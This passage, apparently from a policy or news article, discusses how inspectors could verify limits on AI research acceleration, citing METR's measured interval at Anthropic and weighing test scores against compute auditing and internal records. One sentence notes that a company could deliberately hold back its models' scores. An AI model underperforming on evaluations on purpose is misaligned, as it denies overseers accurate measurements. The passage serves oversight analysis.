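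That proof would be hard to get from test scores. After eleven weeks of unusual access, METR's interval still ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times the old rate, so METR could not have said with confidence whether Anthropic was above or below a limit of twice that rate. A company could also hold back its models' scores on purpose. Inspectors can measure computing power more reliably, but a limit on training runs would miss the kind of acceleration METR found, which did not come from faster growth in training compute. The limit would have to cover the computing power companies use to run AI researchers and their experiments. To check that, inspectors would need access to the companies' internal records, similar to the access METR's embedded team now has at Anthropic.
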